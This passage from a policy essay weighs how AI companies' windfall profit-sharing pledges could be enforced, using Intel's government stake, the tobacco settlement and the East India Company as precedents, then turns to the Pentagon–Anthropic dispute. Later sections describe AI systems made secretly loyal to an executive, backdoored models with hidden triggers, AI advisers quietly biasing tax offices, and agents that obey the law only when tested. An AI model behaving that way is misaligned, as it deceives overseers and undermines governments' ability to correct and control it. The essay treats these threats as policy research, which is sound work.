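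The terms are far more exact than anything in the AI proposals. The government paid $20.47 a share for about 433 million shares. Intel handed over 275 million and placed the rest in escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave money arrived. The government also received a five-year warrant for roughly another 5% at $20 a share, which it can exercise only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrant makes it more expensive for Intel to sell the business the government cares about, and a similar term in an AI pledge could discourage an early sale of technology.

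Intel's filing describes the government's stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. None of the terms sends money to citizens, and any gain belongs to the government. By late October 2026 the stake was worth roughly $41 billion, down from a peak of $61 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

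The Biden administration had required companies with large CHIPS grants to return part of any income that greatly exceeded their forecasts, which was in effect a small windfall clause. Intel's 2025 agreement with the government also cancelled this duty for the $2.2 billion that the company had already received. Taxpayers did well from the exchange because Intel's share price rose, but the agreement shows that one administration can give up a profit-sharing right that its predecessor negotiated.

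Trump's officials have struck many similar deals without congressional approval, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* found that 22 of the 41 stakes had been announced but not yet acquired. A section of the Senate's defence bill would let the Pentagon buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries until 2037, but not in companies like OpenAI. When an interviewer asked Trump in November about a stake in Nvidia, he said, "I would have loved it, but I don't want to get sued."

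### How the tobacco companies pay

The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement had a much firmer legal basis. The states had sued to recover what they spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. They dropped those claims in return for the payments, so nobody could dismiss the companies' promise as a gift. The agreement also didn't need legislation from Congress, unlike an earlier national deal worth $368.5 billion over 25 years, which collapsed in the Senate in June 1998.

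Each payment starts from a base amount, which has been $9 billion a year since 2018. It rises every year by inflation or 3%, whichever is higher. It falls when the companies sell fewer cigarettes than in 1997, by slightly less than the fall in sales:

Payment = base amount × inflation adjustment × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − cigarettes sold ÷ cigarettes sold in 1997)]

Suppose sales are 70% below their 1997 level and 27 years of 3% increases have multiplied the base by 2.22, to about $20 billion. The reduction is 0.98 × 70%, or 68.6%, so the companies owe the remaining 31.4%, which is $6.3 billion. If they sell fewer cigarettes but earn higher profits, they may also owe the states up to a quarter of the profit above a set baseline, but no more than the reduction for lower sales.

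A formula based on the number of cigarettes sold has been easier to apply than one based on profits would be. Governments already count cigarettes in order to tax them, and an independent accounting firm calculates the payments each year. But a charge on each unit sold is also easier to pass on to customers. The companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack on the day they signed, so smokers paid much of the bill. An AI company that owed a fee for each subscription could also pass it on if its competitors owed the same fee, but a charge on profits alone would be harder to pass on.

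Each state can enforce the tobacco settlement in its own courts, but disputes about the size of a payment go to three arbitrators, all former federal judges. Nobody outside the agreement can enforce it, so a smoker whose state never collected its money would have no claim. Every company and state affected by a change to the terms must consent to it.

The companies can't avoid paying by selling their brands, because the agreement requires any buyer to take on the debt. But Florida, which had settled separately in 1997, stopped receiving payments on several Reynolds brands when the company sold them to ITG Brands in 2015. Florida won a court order requiring Reynolds to pay, and a Delaware court later held that ITG had agreed to bear the cost. These rulings took years, although nobody doubted that the brands were still selling.

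### Companies that didn't join

Signing the settlement put cigarette makers at a disadvantage against rivals that hadn't signed, which is the problem O'Keefe and colleagues worried about for AI companies. The states dealt with this by passing nearly identical laws that required each cigarette company to either join the settlement or put money in escrow for every cigarette it sold. The deposit was about 38 cents a pack from 2007, before adjusting for inflation, and the company would get it back after 25 years unless the state won a claim against it.

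An expensive mistake in the original laws let a company recover any deposit above what it would have paid that state under the settlement. Because each state receives a fixed percentage of the national total, a company that sold only in a state with a 2% share could get back about 98% of its deposit almost immediately. Small manufacturers concentrated on a few states and undercut the companies that had signed the settlement, until the states closed the loophole.

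A similar system could apply to AI companies. If three of them agreed to share their profits, a state could require the others to set aside a comparable amount. That would take legislation, and it might draw the complaint that the state was protecting large companies from cheaper competitors. Cigarette makers made that complaint in court without much success.

### Twenty years of disputes over reductions

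The settlement also protects the companies that signed if they lose customers to those that didn't. It cuts their payment by 3% for every percentage point of market share they lose beyond the first two. If their share falls from 99% to 91%, six points count and the cut is 18%, or about $1.1 billion on a $6.3 billion payment. The cut applies only if economists find that the settlement was a significant cause of the loss.

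A state can avoid its share of the cut by proving that it "diligently enforced" its escrow law, and that share then shifts to states that didn't. This gave every state a reason to enforce its law, but the agreement didn't define diligence. The companies claimed more than $1 billion for 2003 alone. In 2013 the arbitrators found that nine of the states still contesting the 2003 cut had been diligent and six had not. Courts in Pennsylvania, Maryland and Missouri later reduced those states' losses, and disputes about later years continued into the 2020s.

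The states still collected most of their money during these disputes, and no major company withdrew from the settlement. Only a fraction of each payment was in dispute because most of the formula was clear. A Windfall Clause would probably produce similar disputes wherever it used a word like "reasonable" or "diligent", so it should require the company to pay the undisputed part on time while the rest is being resolved.

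### How the states spent the money

The tobacco settlement doesn't require states to spend the payments on smokers or public health. According to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, states received $52.6 billion between 2000 and 2005, including money from investors who bought rights to future payments. They allocated 30% to health care, 23% to budget shortfalls and under 4% to tobacco control.

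Some governments gave up decades of settlement income for immediate cash. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2014 that a group of state and local governments had promised to repay $64 billion on bonds that raised $3 billion. A windfall contract could prevent this by stating what the money is for and banning the recipient from selling its rights to future payments. The recipient's own citizens would also need a way to enforce those limits, because a company that has paid in full has no reason to check how the money is spent.

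### A government that profits from the company it regulates

DeHaven compares a government that owns shares to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. The government might buy from the company it partly owns, treat it leniently, or hinder its competitors. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) argues that a public fund may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, warned against nationalisation.

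The tobacco settlement shows how governments can come to protect a company whose payments they depend on. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers of "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, which it said might leave it unable to make its next settlement payment to the states. More than thirty states, which had sued the company a few years earlier, then asked the court for a smaller bond because they needed the money.

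A defender of public shareholdings can argue that a small stake in an AI company might have little effect on how governments regulate it, because they already profit from companies through tax. If a company earns $100 billion and pays 21% in tax, the government gets $21 billion. A 5% stake would add a claim on $3.95 billion of the remaining $79 billion. States also had a financial interest in tobacco sales after 1998, but they still banned smoking in many public places and raised cigarette taxes, even though lower sales cut their settlement payments.

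Tax applies equally to competitors, but owning shares in only one company gives the government a reason to favor that company. If a customer switches from Google to OpenAI, the government loses tax from Google and may gain it from OpenAI. If it owns shares only in OpenAI, it also profits from the switch. Altman's idea of taking an equal percentage from every company would largely remove that bias, but the government would still benefit when the whole industry charges higher prices.

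The choice between voting and non-voting shares is harder. Sanders wants the public to have voting shares so that it can slow AI down, which it couldn't do with a passive stake like the US government's in Intel. But a government with half the votes would set safety rules for companies it partly ran. If a pledge is only meant to share wealth, non-voting shares held by an independent trustee seem clearly better, with safety left to regulators who have no say over the money.

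### A government that gives the money up

A later government might also release a company from its debt, as the Intel agreement released Intel from profit sharing. It might do so to help a struggling employer, win a favour or beat China in AI. Even a statute wouldn't entirely prevent this.

Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, has paid residents a dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut that year's payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's highest court upheld the cut because the dividend depends on an annual appropriation. The fund survived, but residents couldn't legally demand the amount set by the formula, and Sanders's bill would leave American citizens in much the same position.

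The tobacco settlement is better protected because it has many creditors. A governor who wanted to please a cigarette company could neglect to collect her own state's share, but she couldn't cancel what the company owed to the other 45 states. An AI company could make the same promise to several governments and an independent charity, each with the right to sue for its own part. It could also give shares directly to an irrevocable trust, so that the government never owned them and had nothing to waive. A future legislature could still try to seize the trust's shares, but it would probably have to pay for them.

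### Benefits for one country

Sanders's bill reserves the money for people in the United States, although its findings describe AI as built on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and conclude that AI's wealth "must benefit humanity". OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also concentrates on America but says the conversation "must ultimately be global", according to the progress.org summary. 5% of OpenAI shared among eight billion people would be worth about $7.80 per person.

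One reply is that a national fund is easier to create and doesn't stop anyone else from setting one up. Other countries can make their own claims, as Canada did with tobacco. In 2025 a court approved a plan for three cigarette companies to pay C$32.5 billion, mostly to the provinces, with some going to smokers in Quebec. But Canada had courts that could order the companies to pay and a market the companies wanted to keep. A country with few paying AI customers and no AI company within reach of its courts would have far less to bargain with, so its people would depend on a voluntary global pledge or on a richer government's decision to share.

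## A company with an army: the East India Company's payments to Britain

In 1765 the English East India Company, a trading business based in London, took over the collection of Bengal's taxes. Two years later it agreed to pay the British government £400,000 a year to keep that revenue. The company had its own army and ruled millions of people, yet Parliament got money from it and eventually took over its powers.

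### The right to collect Bengal's taxes

Elizabeth I gave the company its first charter in 1600, granting it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Its army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757 and an alliance that included the Mughal emperor at Buxar in 1764. The following year the emperor, Shah Alam II, granted the company the diwani, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. In return, the company had to pay him 2.6 million rupees a year (roughly £300,000) and spend the rest of the revenue on governing the three provinces (Banerjea, 1928, *Indian Finance in the Days of the Company*).

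According to Robins (2012), in *The Corporation That Changed the World*, the company collected £606,000 in taxes in the year before the grant and £2.5 million two years after it. News of the grant reached London in April 1766, when a share cost £165. By Christmas the price was £223, and shareholders had voted to raise their dividend from 6% to 10%.

The company's costs were rising too. *From Ledger to Budget* (Mann, 2002) reports that the directors' rough accounts from January 1767 showed military operations since 1754 had cost £8.5 million, against revenues of £6.3 million. The company had a windfall in revenue, but it is doubtful whether it ever had one in profit, which is what the Windfall Clause would count.

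### £400,000 a year

Britain came out of the Seven Years' War in 1763 with a national debt of £140 million. William Pitt, later Earl of Chatham, became prime minister in 1766 and wanted a parliamentary inquiry into the company. He argued that the state deserved the larger share of Bengal's revenue because the state had contributed more than the company to the conquest "by fleets and men" (quoted in Neill (2019), *The East India Company and Parliament’s “Fateful Decision” of 1767*).

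The company answered that its charters protected its property and that only a court could decide the Crown's claim. The government's lawyers had earlier advised that land the company acquired by treaty or grant was its own property, under the Crown's sovereignty, while conquered land belonged entirely to the Crown. An emperor had granted the company Bengal's taxes just after its army beat him, so both sides had a case.

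Chatham fell ill, and Charles Townshend, the chancellor, negotiated privately with the directors, who had offered to hand over the whole surplus from the territories in exchange for 37 more years of their charter and a 15% dividend. The shareholders thought this too generous to the state and in May 1767 voted themselves a 12.5% dividend instead. Parliament responded by capping the dividend at 10%. It also passed a law that let the company keep the territories for two years in return for £400,000 a year.

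The arrangement settled the money but left open who owned Bengal. The company was paying for a delay, and because the permission lasted only two years, Parliament could soon ask for more. In 1769 the two sides renewed the arrangement for five years and raised the dividend cap to 12.5%.

Robins calls the payment "in effect, a 'windfall tax'", but it was a fixed sum, whereas the Windfall Clause would take a share of profits. The £400,000 was about 27% of the estimated £1.5 million surplus that Mann gives. A 12.5% dividend on the company's share capital of about £3.2 million cost the same amount, so the state was due to receive as much as all the shareholders together.

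The 1769 terms gave the company some relief in bad years by reducing its payment if the dividend fell below 10% and stopping it at 6%. On paper this was a poor design, because cutting the dividend from 10% to 6% would cost the shareholders £128,000 and save the company £400,000. The shareholders instead raised the dividend to 11%, then 12%, then 12.5%. Many had bought shares on credit or hoped to sell them at a profit, so they wanted cash and a high share price more than a healthy company.

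### The crisis of 1772

Much of Bengal's wealth went to the company's employees, who took bribes, traded on their own account and shared in plunder. Robins puts the amount they sent home in 1770–71 at £1,086,255, well over twice what the company owed the Treasury for the year. The 1767 agreement gave the government a claim on the company but not on its employees.

Employees often moved their money by lending it to the company in Bengal and receiving bills of exchange, which the company had to pay in London. Its liability for these bills rose from £296,562 in 1770–71 to £1,577,959 in 1771–72, as Bowen (2009) reports in *The East India Company crisis of 1772*. Staff in Bengal had ignored the directors' limits on them, but refusing to pay the bills would have damaged the company's credit.

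In June 1772 a London banker fled his debts, and some 30 banks failed within three weeks. The company had unsold tea in its warehouses, partly because of a boycott in the American colonies, and it could no longer raise cash easily. It asked the Bank of England for £400,000 in July and another £300,000 two weeks later, but the bank could lend only £200,000 of the second sum. The company also owed the government nearly £1 million in unpaid taxes. By August the directors were secretly telling ministers that they needed at least £1 million.

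That December the company cut its dividend to 6%, the level at which its yearly payment to the state stopped. The government had demanded a share of the company's wealth five years earlier, and now had to decide whether to rescue it.

### What Parliament demanded in 1773

The directors asked for £1.5 million. Parliament lent £1.4 million, equal to three and a half years of the old payments, and suspended its claim to the £400,000 until the company had repaid the loan. Dividends could not exceed 6% in the meantime.

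The Regulating Act of 1773 then imposed controls on the company, and Banerjea lists the main ones. A governor-general and four councillors would run Bengal, and future appointments to that council needed the king's approval. The company had to show ministers its correspondence from India on civil, military and revenue matters, and send accounts to the Treasury every six months. The Act also doubled the shareholding needed for a vote from £500 to £1,000, which disenfranchised 1,246 of the 2,153 shareholders. Lord North, by then prime minister, hoped that richer shareholders would behave better, but Robins thinks the change made it easier for a few men with Indian fortunes to take over.

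Parliament also resolved that territory won by force or treaty belonged to the state, but North didn't pursue this claim, and the company went on collecting Bengal's taxes. Parliament still gained far more control by lending to the company in 1773 than it had by claiming a share of the revenue in 1767.

Britain's later attempts to collect money were less successful. From 1781 the state was entitled to three-quarters of the company's surplus after an 8% dividend, and in 1793 Parliament replaced this with a claim to £500,000 a year if enough surplus remained. Wars in India used up most of the surplus, and the Treasury received very little. The company chose when to fight, within limits, so it had considerable influence over whether there was a surplus to share.

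The Company's accounts would have made any such formula hard to apply. According to Mann, the Calcutta office once left out more than £200,000 of interest payments, and in 1785 the directors complained that the general books had no entries since 1781–82. Some of the confusion probably hid private dealing. A fixed payment of £400,000 didn't depend on these books, which is an advantage over a share of profits when the debtor's accounts are this bad.

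### From supervision to abolition

Parliament took away the company's powers over the next 85 years, usually when a term granted by an earlier Act ran out.

| Year | What Parliament changed | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1784 | A government Board of Control could overrule the directors on policy in India | Its trade and the right to appoint officials |
| 1793 | It renewed the company's privileges for 20 years, and allowed a little private trade | Most of its monopoly |
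| 1813 | It ended the monopoly of trade with India | The China trade and the government of its Indian territories |
| 1833 | It ended the company's commercial business | The government of India, for another 20 years |
| 1858 | The Crown took over India after the uprising of 1857 | Its legal existence, until 1874 |

The shareholders did well even as the company declined. Under the 1833 law, their dividend came out of Indian taxes, so they kept receiving income from India after the company stopped trading, and even after it stopped governing.

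### What kept the company answerable

The company owed two yearly payments in the late 1760s, one to the emperor and one to the British government. The emperor had a good legal claim because he had granted the diwani himself, but he had no army that could make the company pay. The company stopped paying him in the early 1770s, after he moved to Delhi under the protection of the Marathas, a rival power. But it negotiated with the British government, made payments and opened its books.

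One reason was that the company needed Parliament's permission to continue. In 1694 the House of Commons had resolved that all English subjects could trade with the East Indies unless an Act of Parliament prohibited it. *The Government of India*, a digest of the law, treats this resolution as settling that only the legislature could grant such a monopoly. The *East India Company Act 1793* let Parliament end the company's privileges after their 20-year term, on three years' notice. Rival merchants were always ready to take the trade, and Neill writes that many in London would have paid the Treasury well for the chance.

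The company's directors, headquarters and warehouses were also in London, along with many of its shareholders. It sold its Asian goods there and had almost £3 million of them unsold in 1769. A government collecting a debt could seize plenty of property in London without sending soldiers to Bengal. Employees who had made fortunes in India usually wanted to spend the money in Britain, where Parliament could question them. Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, faced an impeachment trial that lasted seven years before the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795.

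The company also depended on the Royal Navy, because its own army could defeat Indian rulers but couldn't protect merchant ships all the way to England. In May 1769 news reached London that a French fleet had entered the Indian Ocean and that the ruler of Mysore had invaded the company's territory. The company's share price fell 16% in a month.

The need for credit was probably the most effective of these pressures in the short run. Parliament could only occasionally threaten not to renew a charter, and carrying out the threat would have disrupted a trade that the Treasury taxed. In 1772 the company needed cash within months, and only the government could provide enough.

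### Shareholders in Parliament

The company also had allies among the people supervising it. Robins says many members of Parliament owned its stock. Neill says up to a third did, but his source is a blog post, so the figure is uncertain. Returning employees bought seats in Parliament, and the City of London opposed Chatham's inquiry because an attack on the company's charter might threaten the City's own.

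Share ownership did not always help the company. When the share price collapsed, members who had lost money became some of its angriest critics. But they were angry partly as investors, and had little personal interest in making the company pay more to the state.

The company gained more lasting influence from its right to appoint officials. A post in India could make a young man rich, and the directors could offer such posts to powerful families. Banerjea considers this influence one reason Parliament settled for "a half measure" in 1813, ending the company's monopoly on Indian trade but leaving it in charge of its territories. An AI company could gain similar influence by offering well-paid jobs, shares or early access to its systems.

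### The people who paid

Bengal's taxpayers had no part in these bargains. The monsoon failed in 1769, and the famine that followed killed 10 million people by Hastings's estimate, or 1.2 million by a modern one. The company continued to collect taxes, and in February 1771 its Calcutta office reported that the amount collected had risen slightly. Hastings later admitted that the revenue had been "violently kept up to its former standard".

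The company spent 90,000 rupees (about £11,000) on famine relief, less than 3% of the £400,000 it paid the British government each year. The payments did not cause the famine, and wars and private profiteering cost Bengal more. But the payments gave the British state its own interest in high tax collections when only the state was strong enough to restrain the company.

The Regulating Act set up a court in Bengal. Banerjea says Parliament intended the court to protect people from oppression. But the Act gave Bengalis no right to a share of the revenue, and they could not vote for the Parliament that decided where the money went. A national AI fund could likewise leave out people abroad who suffer some of AI's harms.

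### Where the comparison with an AI company fails

The East India Company took most of its windfall by force, while an AI company would earn its profits mainly from customers, who can usually go elsewhere unless the company has a monopoly. Parliament also had to renew the East India Company's charter every 20 years, which gave it a regular chance to change the terms. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations with no expiry date, so their home government would not have that chance. A government could create a similar deadline by licensing the most powerful AI systems for a limited period.

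The company's army was also months away by sea, so it was useless against Parliament. An AI company's systems would be running in its own country, perhaps inside the government departments responsible for collecting its payments. Whether the law could still bind such a company is a harder question than any that Parliament faced in 1767.

The sums were smaller too, even for the time. £400,000 was about 4% of the British government's yearly revenue of roughly £10 million. The company in the earlier example would make $5 trillion in profit, about as much as the US federal government now collects in a year.

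It would also have no need to borrow. Mann concludes that the East India Company was almost constantly close to bankruptcy after 1765, and it accepted Parliament's strictest financial terms when it had almost run out of cash. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a somewhat similar position today. They need enormous sums for computing, so investors and governments can still set conditions. Investors and governments would lose most of that leverage once a company could fund itself from its profits.

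## Whether law still binds a company as powerful as a state

A company with windfall profits would be much harder to discipline than the cash-strapped East India Company. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that it would be among the world's most powerful agents and add that the clause would reduce its power a little. But in the 2060 example, the company would still have $4.5 trillion of that year's profit after paying $488.12 billion.

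The 2020 Windfall Clause report suggests five safeguards. The parties could choose courts and laws with wide international reach, in countries that reliably enforce judgments. The company could also give the distributor shares, pay the distributor's lawyers, and let the distributor use any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. How much these safeguards would help depends on how the company tries to escape its pledge.

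### Four ways to escape a debt

A rich company can keep a lawsuit going for years. If it earns 10% a year on its money and owes 5% interest on the overdue $488.12 billion, each year of appeals nets it about $24 billion, far more than its legal bills. Making the company pay the distributor's lawyers would let the distributor afford to continue, but the company would still gain from delay. Charging late interest at a rate close to the company's own return would remove most of that gain.

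Access to the company's AI is less dependable, because the distributor would be using a system built by its opponent and couldn't easily tell whether the advice subtly favoured the company. It would be safer for the company to pay for the distributor to use a competitor's best model, even if that model were slightly weaker.

A company can also move its headquarters, patents and cash to a country whose courts won't help the distributor. Choosing a good court only partly solves this, since many countries don't readily enforce foreign judgments. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that requires their courts to enforce most foreign awards. An AI business is also harder to move than its legal address. A copy of a model can reach another continent within hours, but the company needs large data centres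 there to serve its customers.

If the company expects to lose in court, it can try to change the law. In August 2020 a California judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. The companies and their allies spent about $200 million on a ballot measure exempting the companies, and voters approved it that November. By comparison, 1% of one year's payment in the 2060 example would be $4.9 billion, roughly a third of all spending on America's 2024 federal elections. The US Constitution limits states' power to cancel private contracts, but not Congress's. Contracts under the laws of several countries would help, because the company would have to win over several legislatures.

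Finally, a company might ignore a judgment. This is very difficult today because others carry out judgments. A judge can order a bank to freeze the company's account, and the bank will obey because it needs its licence. To defy the judge, the company would have to persuade its banks, suppliers and customers to take its side, or manage without them. Giving the distributor shares is probably the best of the five safeguards against delay and evasion, but it wouldn't help here, because a company that could ignore a judgment could also delete the distributor from its share register.

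### Why governments repay debts that no court can collect

Courts often can't easily force governments to pay what they owe. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia still hadn't paid when it lost its last appeal in the Dutch courts in October 2025. But most governments repay their debts most of the time, and economists have studied why.

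Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz argued in 1981 that governments repay their debts to protect their reputation. In their model, a country borrows in bad years and repays in good ones. If it defaults, nobody lends to it again, so it repays as long as future loans are worth more to it than the money it owes.

In 1989 Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff argued that the fear of losing lenders' trust isn't enough to make a country repay. A country that owes $10 billion can default, invest the money abroad and draw on it after the next bad harvest instead of borrowing again. They concluded that lenders also need direct sanctions, such as the power to seize a country's exports or cut off its trade credit. In related work that year, they treated repayment as a bargain over those sanctions. If creditors can do only $4 billion of damage, they can't expect to collect more than about $4 billion, however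 much the country owes.

Argentina's creditors had more success blocking its payments than seizing its property. In 2012 a hedge fund with defaulted Argentine bonds persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release. A New York judge barred banks from passing on Argentina's payments to its other bondholders unless Argentina also paid the funds that were suing. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and settled in 2016 under a new president who wanted to borrow abroad.

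Bulow and Rogoff's objection is especially strong for a company with a windfall, which would have little need to borrow. But such a company would still want customers, employees and business partners to trust it, so its reputation could matter in ways that their model leaves out.

A government can also make default harder for itself. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in another 1989 paper that England did this after its revolution of 1688. Charles II had stopped repaying his bankers in 1672. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise money, wealthy lenders had influence in Parliament, and kings later lost the power to dismiss judges at will. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 because people were more willing to lend to it. But interest rates stayed high for decades, so later historians have questioned how much of the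 change the new institutions caused.

An AI company could do something similar by giving an independent trustee a veto over dividends and sales of its technology. The veto would work only if the company's staff and banks respected it, but the chief executive would need many more people's help to break the promise.

### When a company would pay

These ideas give a simple condition. A company pays when:

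expected penalty + lost value of trust > sum owed

A company deciding whether to break its pledge can compare the payment it owes with the expected penalty plus the value of trust. The expected penalty is the chance that a court or government succeeds in enforcing the pledge, multiplied by what the company would then lose. The value of trust is the profit the company would lose that year because customers and staff left. An efficient breach is judged by the same comparison without the value of trust. Suppose the company owes $488 billion for the year and would lose $540 billion, including interest and costs, if enforcement succeeded. Its expected penalty is then $540 billion multiplied by the chance of enforcement succeeding.

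| The company's position | Chance of enforcement | Expected penalty | Lost trust | Total | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts can reach its money, and customers can easily leave | 95% | $513 billion | $300 billion | $813 billion | Yes |
| It can delay cases and influence lawmakers | 50% | $270 billion | $250 billion | $520 billion | Yes, narrowly |
| It has its own computing, power and security, and customers have no alternative | 5% | $27 billion | $50 billion | $77 billion | No |

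The percentages and trust values are invented, but they show how easily the answer can change. If the chance of enforcement in the second row fell from 50% to 40%, the total would be $466 billion and the company would refuse. In the third row, the company might still offer a settlement but would have no reason to pay more than about $77 billion.

A company might also stop paying permanently and accept the lasting damage to its reputation. If no court could force it to pay, it would compare the share of profit it owed with the share it would lose by defaulting. In the 2060 example it owes 9.8% of its profit, so the promise is self-enforcing only if defaulting would cost it more than that.

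The Windfall Clause's illustrative brackets would give the company more reason to break its promise as it grows, because the share of profits it owes rises to 34% when those profits reach 20% of gross world product. By then its customers would probably have fewer alternatives, so it would also have less to lose by breaking it. A flat rate of, say, 5% would commit the company to less money, but the company would be more likely to keep paying if courts lost their power over it.

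### What an AI company can't do without

For now, leading AI companies depend heavily on outsiders. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The American, Dutch and Taiwanese governments could therefore stop a company from getting new chips. A cutoff would weaken the company gradually, because its existing chips would keep working for several years.

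Cutting off electricity would work much faster. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as 800,000 American homes. A company can build its own power station, but it still needs fuel, permits and land. Police could also occupy the buildings, since they can't be moved abroad.

Staff and customers can pressure a company without any government's help, as OpenAI's employees did when they forced their board to take Sam Altman back. But those employees were protecting their chief executive, and employees who owned shares might not want their company to give away half a trillion dollars. Customers can also switch to a competitor, unless one company is far ahead.

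A government might also hesitate to use its power. If hospitals, banks and ministries ran on the company's AI, switching off its data centres would disrupt all of them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used some of this power against Anthropic. The department had been using Anthropic's AI, Claude, and wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

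On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump then posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

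These two posts immediately led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. The company feared losing half or more of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for the year. This happened without a court order, which suggests that a government can impose a large penalty on an AI company within days, long before a lawsuit over a debt would finish.

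The courts then limited what the government could do. In March the judge in California suspended the measures, and in August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make defence contractors boycott the company. But the Pentagon had also made a designation under a second law, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one.

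Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as not requiring malicious intent by the supplier. The dissenting judge thought both laws required it. The Pentagon can therefore bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't ban Claude across the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

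The case isn't over. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

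The dispute is good evidence that states can still hurt AI companies, but weaker evidence that states can make them obey. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the Pentagon's ban was still in force when the company sold shares to the public later that year at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. The government was also punishing Anthropic for withholding something it wanted. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his senior officials wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, and by April the White House was discussing how to work with the company on its new model, Mythos.

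Hegseth could take the risk partly because, as he told Anthropic, he had many other suppliers. A company with a windfall might be so far ahead that a government had no good substitute. The Pentagon had some protection even against depending on one supplier, since Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. But the appeals court accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude in advance to refuse certain tasks. If a company did that with systems that collected taxes or enforced judgments, it could weaken the government without cutting off service.

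### When nobody needs to be persuaded

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research nonprofit Forethought, considers a more extreme case, in which a few people use AI to seize a country. It points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do all those jobs would remove this limit on their power, especially if it obeyed a single leader.

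The head of an AI company who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could also order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to later ones, some of which might eventually run an army's robots. Researchers have already built experimental models that act on a hidden goal only when a particular signal appears. Forethought also worries that a few executives could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons research and political strategy.

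All this requires AI far beyond the systems of 2025, as the report acknowledges. It estimates that by 2030 companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, but only if the AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain. Robots would also have to match human soldiers and manual workers. According to the report, precautions could make the risk very low. For example, armies could buy AI from several suppliers, and independent experts could check it for hidden loyalties.

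A company would need much less power to avoid a debt than to stage a coup. If AI systems loyal to the company advised the tax office, searched for the company's assets and drafted court documents, they could make small mistakes in its favour for years. A government might never learn that it had lost the ability to collect. Precautions against coups would also protect a Windfall Clause, particularly a rule that courts and tax officials can't use AI from the company they are dealing with.

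### AI agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies design AI agents to obey the law, even when the person in charge tells them not to. The paper defines AI agents as systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts.

Suppose a finance director tells an employee to move $400 billion to a new foreign company the day before a judgment. The employee may refuse because she could go to prison. An AI agent does not fear prison, so its designers would have to make it refuse. If agents did most of the company's work and all refused such orders, a chief executive would find it hard to hide assets, forge accounts or bribe a judge.

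The proposal gives AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons with rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) looks for existing parallels to that status, including one in Spanish law, and examines the technical obstacles. One serious obstacle is that an agent might obey the law in tests but break it when nobody is checking. The company would also normally train its own agents, so it could remove the requirement to obey the law from the ones that handled its money.

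Even an honest law-following agent might not protect a benefit pledge very well. Breaking a contract usually isn't a crime, so an agent could help a company refuse a windfall payment and object only once a court had ordered the company to pay. It could also help with lawful lobbying, repeated appeals or a move overseas. The distributor would be better protected if the money were already in a trust, because taking it back would clearly break the law and might be theft.

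Governments could make the rule harder to avoid by refusing to buy agents that don't follow it. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that officials should verify that agents will obey the law before giving them government power. Procurement is probably the most practical place to start, since governments are large customers and already test the software they buy.

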